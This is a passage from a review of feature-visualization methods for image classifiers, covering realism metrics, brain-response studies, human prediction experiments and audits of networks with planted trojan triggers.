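VITAL's accuracy and much of its FID follow from its objective. ResNet50 computes its class outputs from its last block by averaging each channel over all positions and then taking weighted sums of the averages. VITAL's target for a channel is the average of the references' sorted activations, and sorting a list doesn't change its mean. In the earlier example, both references had a mean of 2.5, and so did the target. If a picture meets the targets in the last block, each of its channel averages is therefore the mean of the references' averages for that channel, and its logit for every class is the mean of theirs. ResNet50 will nearly always choose the right class for such a picture. The FID in the table compares the same channel averages, so VITAL directly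 pushes the FID's first term towards zero. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the FID is "aligned with our objective". Fel and colleagues had similarly left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because such methods would get better realism scores by construction.

The ranking of methods can also depend on which network supplies the features for the FID. For pictures of the class outputs of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the Fourier method beat MACO with ConvNeXt's own features (59.6 against 62.6) but lost with ResNet50's (453.9 against 369.6). For DenseNet121, DeepInversion beat VITAL with its own features from DenseNet121 (0.20 against 0.27) but lost with ResNet50's (93.3 against 79.4).

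Realism scores can also conflict. When Görgün and colleagues reduced the number of reference photographs from 50 to 5, the FID improved from 58.8 to 40.3, but CLIP recognized only 57.6% of the pictures. Averaging fewer references probably makes the pictures more varied, which improves the FID, but also leaves more oddities in each one, which make it harder to recognize.

CLIP takes no part in VITAL's search, so CLIP recognition doesn't follow as directly from VITAL's objective. It is good evidence that the pictures show recognizable objects, but not that the objects came from the network under study. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, CLIP recognition fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The network was the same, so the 19-point drop must have come from the change in references. For one vision transformer,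 CLIP even recognized VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%), probably because averaging over references produces a more typical example than most single photographs.

None of these scores can separate what comes from the network from what the method has borrowed. Suppose a method never ran the network and just returned a random photograph with the right label. CLIP would recognize roughly 69% of its pictures, their FID would be close to zero, and other classifiers would label most of them correctly. The method would match or beat every method in the table on realism without explaining anything about the network. Finding out what the network contributed takes something like the origin test.

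Units inside a network have no class name to check, so Görgün and colleagues compared activations. For 90 units of ResNet50, they estimated the probability that a synthetic picture activates a unit more strongly than a photograph from the unit's top 50 does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. For these units, VITAL tries to match the image patches that activate them most, which should produce a score of about 0.5. The low scores for the other two are harder to explain, because Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic pictures usually activate units substantially more than photographs do, and one of their altered models relies on this difference. The two groups studied different units with different settings, so a researcher who needs strong activations should measure them for the units in question.

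### Pictures tested on brains

Neuroscientists can't compute gradients through living cells, so they either search for pictures without gradients or train a network to predict the cells' responses and run the search on that network. With the second approach, they can test whether the pictures also activate the living cells, a check that has no exact counterpart in artificial networks.

*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) tests the first approach on artificial units, where the researchers could compare the results with many photographs. In each of 500 rounds, their method, XDream, shows the unit 20 images from a generator and uses the activations to choose the next 20. For one example unit, the best generated image had an activation of 72.42, while the best of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs reached 40.55. A generative prior thus doesn't keep activations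 within the range that photographs cause. This is only one unit, but an activation 1.8 times that of the best photograph clearly shows that the network doesn't process the generated image quite as it processes photographs.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) took the second approach with macaques. They predicted the responses of cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, from one layer of a deep network, and the images they generated drove those cells. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) likewise used a predictive model to search for the images that most excite neurons in mice. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people. They measured responses with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They worked as follows:

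1. Show volunteers two hours of film clips while recording the response of each voxel, a block of brain tissue about 3 millimeters across.
2. Run the same clips through Inception V3, an image classifier, and reduce the activations from 21 of its layers to about 78,000 numbers per frame.
3. Fit a weighted sum of these numbers to each voxel's responses.
4. Average the weights over a brain region and subtract the average for all five regions in the study, which leaves what sets this region apart.
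5. Search for an image that maximizes the result, using Fourier parametrization and random transformations for 2,500 steps.
6. Show the images to people in the scanner.

The pictures for a face region contained recognizable parts of faces, and those for a scene region looked like landscapes or streets. In both participants in the first scanning experiment, four of the five regions responded more to their own pictures than to pictures made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant, but only in the face region for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart then made pictures from the average model of four people and showed them to four others. This time the difference was significant in the face region, the body region and an early visual area.

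This is a stronger test than transfer between classifiers, because brains and Inception V3 differ far more than two networks trained on the same photographs. Noise that exploits the gradients of Inception V3 would be unlikely to activate the intended region of another person's brain. Bladon and Bent, by contrast, tested their pictures only on the model that produced them, so their finding that the pictures for the first two visual areas were sometimes indistinguishable could reflect either the brain or a weakness of the model.

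Some of the pictures' content may still come from Inception V3. The model represents a region's preferences only through features this classifier has learned, so a picture for the face region may contain a collar that the region ignores, like the grass under the lawn mower. The scans can't reveal this, because the face would activate the region with or without the collar.

Diffusion models are another source of image content. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) guides a diffusion model with a model of human brain responses to produce complex, realistic scenes for higher visual areas. It mentions concurrent work doing something similar for macaque V4 with grayscale images. Shinkle and Lescroart avoid such generators so that they can use many more kinds of network.

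Recordings from a brain could also show how much a prior lowers the actual response. Suppose a model of the cells predicts a response of 10 to a picture made by plain optimization and 6 to one made with a diffusion model, and the measured responses are 4 and 5. The predicted advantage of plain optimization would then be an error of the model, and the prior would not have lowered the response. If the measured responses were 9 and 5, the prior would have suppressed something that the cells respond to. Activation in an artificial network needs no such check, because the search runs on the network itself.

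The fMRI study does not show whether the brain processes the synthetic pictures as it processes photographs. It compared pictures made for different regions and found that a face region responds more strongly to pictures made for it than to pictures made for scene regions. It did not include photographs of faces. Adding them to the same scans would show whether the synthetic pictures activate a face region as strongly as photographs do. Comparing the pattern of responses across all the visual areas would come closer to the test that Inception-V1 failed.

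## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

A picture can score well on every measure in the previous section and still be useless to the person looking at it. The prediction test from the first section measures whether people who have seen a unit's pictures can predict how the unit will respond to new images. Since 2020, researchers have run versions of this test with more than two thousand people.

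*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's usefulness as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people can often guess the answer from the test images alone. The survey also defines a measure of debugging, how many more errors people repair when they have the explanation. Debugging is closer to an auditor's work, but some of the experiments below measure only prediction, and others measure neither.

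### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that most later studies adapted. Each trial is about one channel of Inception-V1:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it as little as possible on the other.
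2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One comes from the photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the channel most, the other from those that activate it least.
3. The participant clicks on the photograph they expect to activate the channel more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the correct answer.

The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or dataset examples, and a third condition had no reference images. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

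The task in Borowski and colleagues' experiment is easier than any of the three grades of prediction that Geirhos and colleagues distinguish. In the easiest of those grades, a person judges whether a single image is nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum. Borowski and colleagues' participants know that the two photographs come from opposite extremes and only have to decide which is which. The task was deliberately easy, to estimate the most that the explanatory pictures could help.

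The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 channels. The participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic pictures and in 92% with photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

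A second experiment with 23 participants and 80 channels varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online, with 130 people for each kind of reference (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Experiment | References per trial | Synthetic pictures | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
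| First, 10 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

The 82% in the paper's abstract is the highest of three estimates for the same kind of trial. If we assume a participant either knows the answer or guesses, the share of trials in which they know it is twice the accuracy, minus 1. This gives 64% for synthetic pictures in the first experiment and 30% in the online repeat, compared with 84% and 68% for dataset examples. The online repeat used fewer channels, all from one type of filter, which may explain part of the drop. Less careful participants may also explain some of it, but carelessness should have lowered both results, and the result for synthetic pictures fell by about twice as many points.

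The single-picture result matters because many publications show only one picture per unit. With one picture, people predict the unit's response incorrectly more than a quarter of the time, even when that picture is a dataset example.

In the second experiment, the 10 experts and 13 non-experts did not differ significantly in accuracy, and both groups did better with dataset examples. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published pictures make the method look better than it is, by including nine channels that they or Olah and colleagues had picked for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on random channels. The difference was significant when the researchers analyzed both kinds of reference together (p = 0.035), but not for either kind alone. With nine such channels and ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though a very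 large one is unlikely.

Results for single channels suggest that synthetic pictures and dataset examples can complement each other. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic pictures and nine with dataset examples, and for another channel it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel are too few to be sure of this.

A correct choice also doesn't show that a participant understood the unit. Participants said they relied on colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and some ruled out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not explain how they had done it.

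The synthetic pictures activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search early to match the photographs' activations, the pictures had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so they used the full-strength pictures in the experiments.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A defender of synthetic pictures could object that choosing between two unrelated photographs doesn't test the main advantage of synthetic pictures. *Feature Visualization* argued that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what accompanies the cause. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how changing part of an image affects the response. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, covering the eye should lower its activation and covering an ear should not. Dataset examples show the eye and the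 ear together, so they should be less helpful for predicting this difference.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this prediction on 18 channels of Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and placed a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, at every possible position. They kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both versions next to nine reference images and chose the one they thought the "machine" would favor.

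The experiment involved 323 crowdsourced participants, and the main analysis covers 50 people in each of five conditions, all of whom passed attention checks. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% of the time with dataset examples, a mixture of both, or dataset examples blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Without reference images they were right 60% of the time, so each kind of reference raised accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the small benefit.

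Simple rules that ignore the references came close to these results. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object more visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the version whose square hides the less varied patch. People with references therefore did only about four percentage points better than they could have done with either rule.

This is evidence against the causal claim, but the test is coarse. For the eye unit, the version with the lowest activation covers the eye and, because the square is large, probably much of the face. The version with the highest activation may cover some grass. Someone who thinks the unit detects eyes and someone who thinks it detects dog faces would both correctly choose the version with the covered grass. To distinguish these two interpretations, a trial would have to compare covering the eye with covering the rest of the face.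 Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size limit the test's precision. The experiment shows that synthetic pictures gave people no measurable advantage in judging causal effects at this scale, but the pictures might still contain finer causal information.

Accuracy also varied widely between channels, from close to chance or just above it for most to high for a few. People tended to do better when the two versions differed more in activation. The squares do not seem to have disrupted the network much, since its five most likely classes before covering overlapped with those after covering in 97.8% of the images.

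### MACO and the older Fourier method

Fel and colleagues used the covering task to test whether MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image, gives people more useful pictures than the older Fourier method. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, which left 174. Each person saw MACO pictures with the transparency mask, MACO pictures without it, Fourier pictures or no pictures. The units were 19 class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "peacock", in each of three networks.

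In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time. The second square often covered the background, and anyone can guess that covering the main object matters more. For the main study, Fel and colleagues placed the second square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Compared with no pictures, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it, although the difference between the two versions was not significant. Subtracting the reported comparisons gives a gain of 0.26 for the Fourier method, which was not significant either. If people without pictures were right 60% of the time, these gains would correspond to the following accuracies:

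| Pictures | Gain in log-odds | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic pictures raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, a gain of 0.30 in log-odds. The gain in the other study was almost the same, at 0.26, so the Fourier method may well have helped slightly in both, even though the effect was significant in only one. The studies used different units and networks, however, so the close match could be a coincidence.

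Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the Fourier method. This is good evidence that the choice of regularizer affects how well people predict a unit's response. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because every unit was a class output. Someone who recognizes broccoli in a picture can choose the version in which the broccoli is still visible, without learning anything about how the network recognizes it. Whenever the second square covers a different object, the word "broccoli" would be enough to make that choice. The study had no condition in which people saw only the class name, and none in which they saw dataset examples, so it can't show whether people learned anything from the pictures beyond the class name.

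Fel and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that MACO also helps people understand deeper networks while the older method does not. In the statistical model they chose, each method helps equally in all three networks. An alternative that let the benefit differ between networks fitted about as well (11,482 against 11,481 on a measure where lower is better), so it remains unclear whether MACO has a particular advantage in deeper ones. Overall, people found the vision transformer harder to predict than the other two networks.

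### Resemblance is easier to test than prediction

For VITAL, which matches a picture's activations to those of reference images, Görgün and colleagues ran a study with 58 people and three tasks:

1. Given a class name, score from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture fits it.
2. Given the image patches that most activate a unit inside the network, score how well each picture fits them.
3. Given only a picture, describe it in a word or short phrase. A language model then measures how close the description is to the class name.

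VITAL did best on all three. On the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. The lowest 5% of its descriptions scored below about 0.5, while the lowest 5% for the other methods scored below about 0.25.

None of these tasks requires participants to predict a unit's response. The first two measure resemblance to something the participant can already see. The second task's design also favors VITAL, because VITAL uses such patches as its reference images. The third is stricter because participants get no hint, but the correct answer is still a label that people assigned, so a random photograph from the class would score very well, as it would on realism.

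Görgün and colleagues also ran a separate study of 42 people using the covering task, which does measure prediction. It included four class outputs and nine inner units of ResNet50:

| Pictures | Class outputs | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages and the design imply 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the inner units. VITAL therefore beat MACO by three answers on the class outputs and eight on the inner units. Even if we treat all the answers as independent, the eight-answer lead falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. The paper reports no condition without pictures, and people in the MACO pilot scored 83% without any, so a large part of these high scores may come from the test images. VITAL's result for inner units is promising,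 but confirming it would take a larger study that includes a condition without pictures. This study also left out dataset examples, so neither study shows whether the newer pictures help people more than photographs do.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used a different measure to evaluate EnergyDPS, the diffusion-based method from the section on generative priors. Before scoring each set of pictures, raters had to describe what the pictures had in common, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. Two AI models, including GPT-5.4, also gave EnergyDPS higher scores than MACO. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists consistency between viewers as a measure separate from utility. The difference is important because if a prior adds grass to every picture of a lawn mower, all the viewers will mention grass and may all be wrong about the unit.

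### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, testing 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks differed in size, design and training data, and the largest training set contained 400 million images.

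People were right about 80% of the time with dataset examples, whatever the network. Synthetic pictures were less helpful for every network. No newer network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, which was almost ten years old by then. Adversarial training made synthetic pictures more helpful, as the clearer pictures from robust networks would suggest. People did significantly better with synthetic pictures from a robust ResNet-50 than with ones from an ordinary ResNet-50. Dataset examples were still much more useful, even for the robust network.

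The researchers then made the test photographs slightly less extreme, using two versions of ResNet-50. They replaced the photographs that activated a unit most and least with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of all photographs do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures. It also dropped sharply with dataset examples, and fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic pictures at those levels because accuracy with them was already so low.

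The less extreme photographs may activate a unit for different reasons than the reference images do. The researchers looked for separate groups of activations and found a single smooth distribution, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit can respond equally strongly to two different things. Units whose responses were easy to predict with extreme photographs were not always easy to predict with less extreme ones.

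These results fit the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, which show that a function's extremes guarantee almost nothing about its other values. People who had seen only the extremes could recognize other extreme images but could predict little about the rest. The 82% and 92% accuracies from the first experiment therefore apply only to a small minority of photographs. An auditor who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs can't expect accuracy close to that.

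### A formula that predicts how people will do

These experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 answers from participants and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a formula based on DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people.

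Call the strongly activating test photograph q₊ and the weakly activating one q₋. Let E₊ and E₋ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[(s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)) − (s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant that sets how confident the formula is. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.5. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.15) = 0.45. It is positive, so p is above one half and the formula favors the right photograph. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

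Across units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to choose the untested units in two networks that should be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants did best on the easy group and worst on the hard group. These tests used dataset examples as references, so they provide less evidence about synthetic pictures.

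With the formula, the researchers compared over 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined six vision models and found no significant correlation between their accuracy on ImageNet and how interpretable people found them. This doesn't contradict the larger comparison, because the correlations were also negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and with only six models a rank correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.89 to be significant.

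The formula measures only which test photograph looks more like the references, not what the unit computes. Since it predicts people's accuracy about as well as the noise allows, people may also be matching images by appearance without working out what the unit detects. The correlation doesn't prove this, because units with a clear meaning probably also have similar-looking examples.

Other automatic measures assess the examples themselves. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and how many unrelated themes they contain, and tests with people whether these scores match human perception. A high clarity score would not show whether people can predict the unit's response to new inputs.

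### How the test photographs affect the result

If people match images by appearance, dataset examples have a built-in advantage, because the test images are photographs from the same ranking. In the nine-reference trials of Borowski and colleagues, the strongly activating test photograph for a channel always ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, just below the photographs used as references. The researchers anticipated this objection and argued that explanations should help us understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the goal is only to predict responses to similar photographs, and dataset examples are the better tool for that. It is less convincing as an argument about which references reveal more of what causes the response.

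For the eye unit from the section on dataset examples, with 2,000 photographs of whole dog faces and 20 close-ups of an eye, about 99% of the strongly activating test photographs would show a whole face. Someone who had concluded from dataset examples that the unit detects dog faces would be right in about 99% of trials, even if they got every close-up wrong. Someone who had learned from a synthetic picture that it detects eyes would be right in all of them. The first experiment had margins of error of 2 to 4 points, so it could not have detected this difference. Averaging accuracy over such photographs would hide the benefit of synthetic pictures, even if they worked perfectly.

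The same arithmetic applies to unexpected features. If a unit also responds to a yellow sticker that appears in one of 200 strongly activating photographs, missing the sticker lowers a participant's score by half a percentage point. Asking more people to judge the same kind of photographs would narrow the margin of error, but the sticker would still hardly affect the average score.

Experimenters could choose test images that distinguish between possible explanations of the unit, rather than choosing them by how strongly they activate it. For the eye unit, these could include the edited photographs described earlier and photographs from the middle of the activation range. Reporting accuracy separately for each group of images would show where a person's idea of the unit is wrong. These images would also fairly test the supposed advantage of synthetic pictures, because for some of them the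 dataset examples would lead people to the wrong answer.

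## Whether the pictures reveal what an auditor does not expect

An auditor who suspects that a network reacts to a yellow sticker can paste one onto photographs and measure the effect. Synthetic pictures would be most useful when nobody suspects anything, because the search could find a feature that no one had thought to test. But regularizers may tend to remove such features.

### The argument about expectation

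The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers adjust the regularizer until the pictures look right to them.
2. A picture looks right when it shows what they expect the unit to detect.
3. An unexpected feature makes a picture look wrong, so researchers tend to reject the settings that reveal it.

If all three are true, the pictures that reach an auditor will mostly confirm what people already believed about the network.

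Good evidence supports the first premise. Yosinski et al. and Nguyen et al. both chose their settings by looking at the pictures they produced. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that this dependence is unavoidable. Nobody can interpret the noise from an unconstrained search, so intuitive understanding is possible only after a regularizer has translated the network's state into something like a natural image. Offert calls this a "pre-interpretation", because part of the interpreting has happened before anyone looks at the picture.

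The second premise is only partly true. Researchers may also prefer a picture because it is sharp and easy to recognize, whatever it shows. Choosing pictures for clarity removes features without a recognizable form, such as faint textures, but can leave unexpected objects, while choosing pictures that resemble the expected object removes both those features and unexpected objects.

The third premise depends on how many pictures the researcher selects for publication. Suppose a researcher makes ten pictures for the "dumbbell" output, each with different settings, and three of them show an arm. If the researcher publishes one at random, readers have a 30% chance of seeing the arm. They will see it if all ten are published, but not if the researcher publishes only the picture that looks most like a dumbbell with no arm. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one.

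Fel and colleagues accept part of the argument. They acknowledge that MACO may hide spurious features and that a picture revealing one might score worse on their own measures. They still recommend feature visualizations as a way to combat confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief.

### Surprises that regularized pictures have revealed

The best-known counterexample comes from Google's *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The researchers started from random noise and searched for images that a classifier would label as dumbbells. The pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

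Mordvintsev and colleagues used a regularizer that required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlations between neighboring pixels. This constraint includes no information about arms, so the arms in the dumbbell images almost certainly came from the network. We could be much less sure of this with a generative prior. However, they do not report whether the network failed to recognize photographs of dumbbells without arms, which an auditor would want to know.

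Offert describes a surprise that appeared despite a strong prior. Gabriel Goh used the 2016 generator method to study open_nsfw, a network that Yahoo built to detect pornography. The images the network scored as least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the training data had probably included such scenes as examples of harmless images. This is plausible, but Yahoo had not released the training data, and the generator may have contributed some of the scenery. Testing the network on photographs of landscapes and other harmless subjects, such as offices, would show whether it scores landscapes as less pornographic than the others.

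In a more recent example, Görgün and colleagues used VITAL to study the three channels most relevant to ResNet50's "pineapple" output. The pictures showed groups of fruit, and they interpreted this as a sign of overfitting because many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. VITAL builds its pictures from image patches that activate the channel, so an auditor might have noticed the same thing in the patches.

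All three surprises were things that people could easily name. They show that regularization doesn't remove every unexpected feature, but they are successes that researchers chose to report. To find out how often pictures miss a fault, we need networks whose faults are known in advance.

### Planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault makes the network tend to give a wrong label when an image contains a particular trigger. There were four of each type:

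- **Patches:** for example, the network labels any photograph with a smiley sticker "bullfrog".
- **Styles:** the network labels any photograph redrawn in the texture of elephant skin "ice cream".
- **Objects:** the network tends to label photographs that contain a fork "cicada".

The researchers planted the faults by training the network for two more passes through the data, with wrong labels on about one image in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

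They then made 100 pictures per fault with each method and kept the ten that best met that method's objective. For each method, 100 people used these pictures to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows how often people chose correctly, averaged over the four faults of each type.

| Method | Patches | Objects | Styles | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
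| Class output, Fourier method | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Class output, CPPN | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch, no generator | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Adversarial patch, searching a generator's code | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Adversarial patch, retraining a generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
| Natural image patches | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All methods together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

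The first two methods are ordinary activation maximization. A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, and the search adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. Most of the other methods search for a small patch that makes the classifier mislabel other images when pasted into them. TABOR does this with penalties on the patch's size, and the natural-image method looks for real patches that resemble synthetic ones. The researchers also tested pictures of units inside the network, which helped less than CPPN pictures of the class output.

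When both methods visualized the same class outputs, people did no better than chance with the Fourier method and were right 37% of the time with the CPPN. An auditor who used only the Fourier method could have concluded that there was nothing to find. The CPPN hadn't learned from photographs, so a method doesn't need a generative prior to reveal a planted fault.

Accuracy on objects was 25% with adversarial patches made without a generator and 80% with those made by searching a generator's code, but accuracy on patches hardly differed (48% and 51%). The generator may be good at producing forks and donuts but less suited to a green star. The methods differ in other ways too, and four faults per type is a small sample, but the result suggests that a generative prior helps most when the fault looks like something the generator can produce.

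Stronger faults were not necessarily easier to find. The elephant-skin style caused the wrong label in every test image, while the fork did so in only 31%. With all methods together, 88% of people identified the fork and 4% the elephant skin. This supports a narrower version of the argument about expectation, that regularized pictures can reveal unexpected objects but tend to miss features people can't easily recognize. But styles may also be hard to match to the answer options, even in a faithful picture.

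Some pictures misled people. For the fork, 98% of people answered correctly with pictures from the search through the generator's code, but only 1% did with those from the retrained generator. If 100 people were guessing, the chance of one or fewer correct answers would be about 1 in 40,000, so the second set of pictures must have led people towards a wrong option. This is a good reason to use several methods, although showing all of them together was only slightly better than the best single method (49% against 47%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

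This task was easier than a real audit because participants only had to recognize the trigger in a list and because, as Casper and colleagues note, planted faults tend to create especially strong associations.

### Naming a fault without a list

The researchers had also planted four secret faults, which were used in a later competition described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Teams had to name the trigger for each without a list of options. The rules, in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed any method but only one guess per fault from each entrant. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two got all four right, two got three and one got only the spoon. Teams could also submit methods to beat the 49% record on the original 12 faults, and one team beat it.

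Several successful teams searched for features that did not belong to the target class. The team that set the new record and found all four secret faults trained a generator to produce patches that caused the wrong label but did not resemble the target class. It also looked for differences between the faulty network's predictions and those of a clean one. Another team, which found three of the faults, also penalized resemblance to the class.

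TextCAVs, the other entry to find all four, measured how sensitive a class output was to many written concepts instead of making pictures. It then subtracted a clean network's sensitivities to the same concepts. Suppose the faulty network's "drum" output has a sensitivity of 5.1 to "drumsticks" and 1.5 to "carrot", while the clean network's sensitivities are 5.0 and 0.1. Ranking by the faulty network's sensitivity puts "drumsticks" first, but ranking by the difference puts "carrot" first (1.4, against 0.1 for "drumsticks"). An auditor can't use this method without a comparable clean network, which the developer may be unable or unwilling to provide.

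One team found three of the four planted faults using activation maximization with weak regularizers. Maximizing the logit had tended to hide the faults behind stronger, ordinary features of the class, so the team changed the objective and rewarded differences between pictures. Ordinary features still dominated many of the results. This problem is separate from making pictures look natural, because if an insect's wings raise the "cicada" output more than a fork does, a search for the maximum may show only wings even without a regularizer.

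Later competitions have extended this kind of test to other data. In one, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), participants had to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

### Missed faults when nobody is looking

People's expectations can't explain every failure. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, replaced the viewer with a measure of how similar two images look. They trained 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and compared their pictures with those of 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. The pictures were caricatures: for a given photograph, the search looks for an image that exaggerates the photograph's activations in one layer. A network's anomaly score was

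(average distance from its pictures to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

A network counted as detected if it scored higher than every normal one. Caricatures detected all six networks with planted triggers that altered pixels, but only one of four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner. They missed all three networks trained without one of the classes and the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

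The printed number is a simple spurious feature. The first test used ordinary photographs without it, which may explain some of the misses, so Denain and Steinhardt also tested photographs with the number added. These should have had higher anomaly scores than photographs without it. In 27 of 28 combinations of network and layer, the photograph with the number scored higher 39% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The relevant information was therefore missing from these visualizations before anyone interpreted them.

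Denain and Steinhardt use the term "counterauditing" for planting faults to check whether auditors find them. They made their tests easy on purpose, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

### Lesions in brain scans

Medical images are a harder case because people often don't know what a feature should look like. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain-scan slices. One dataset had round, soft-edged lesions, and another had square, sharp-edged ones. They trained a small network on each dataset to detect the lesions, and a third network to distinguish male from female brains in unaltered scans.

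They then made pictures of channels in each layer. The regularizers included rotations, shifts, changes in size and brightness, total variation and a bilateral filter. By the third layer, the pictures for the square-lesion network contained repeated rectangles, and those for the round-lesion network included a honeycomb of circles. None of the regularizers contains squares or circles, so these shapes almost certainly came from the networks.

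The pictures for the third network were blurry and hard to interpret, although it classified 92% of brains correctly. Eitel and colleagues suggest that this network had not finished learning, because it had much less data and a harder task. But it may instead rely on many small differences that don't form a recognizable shape. The pictures can't show which explanation is right, and there was no planted feature to check the pictures against.

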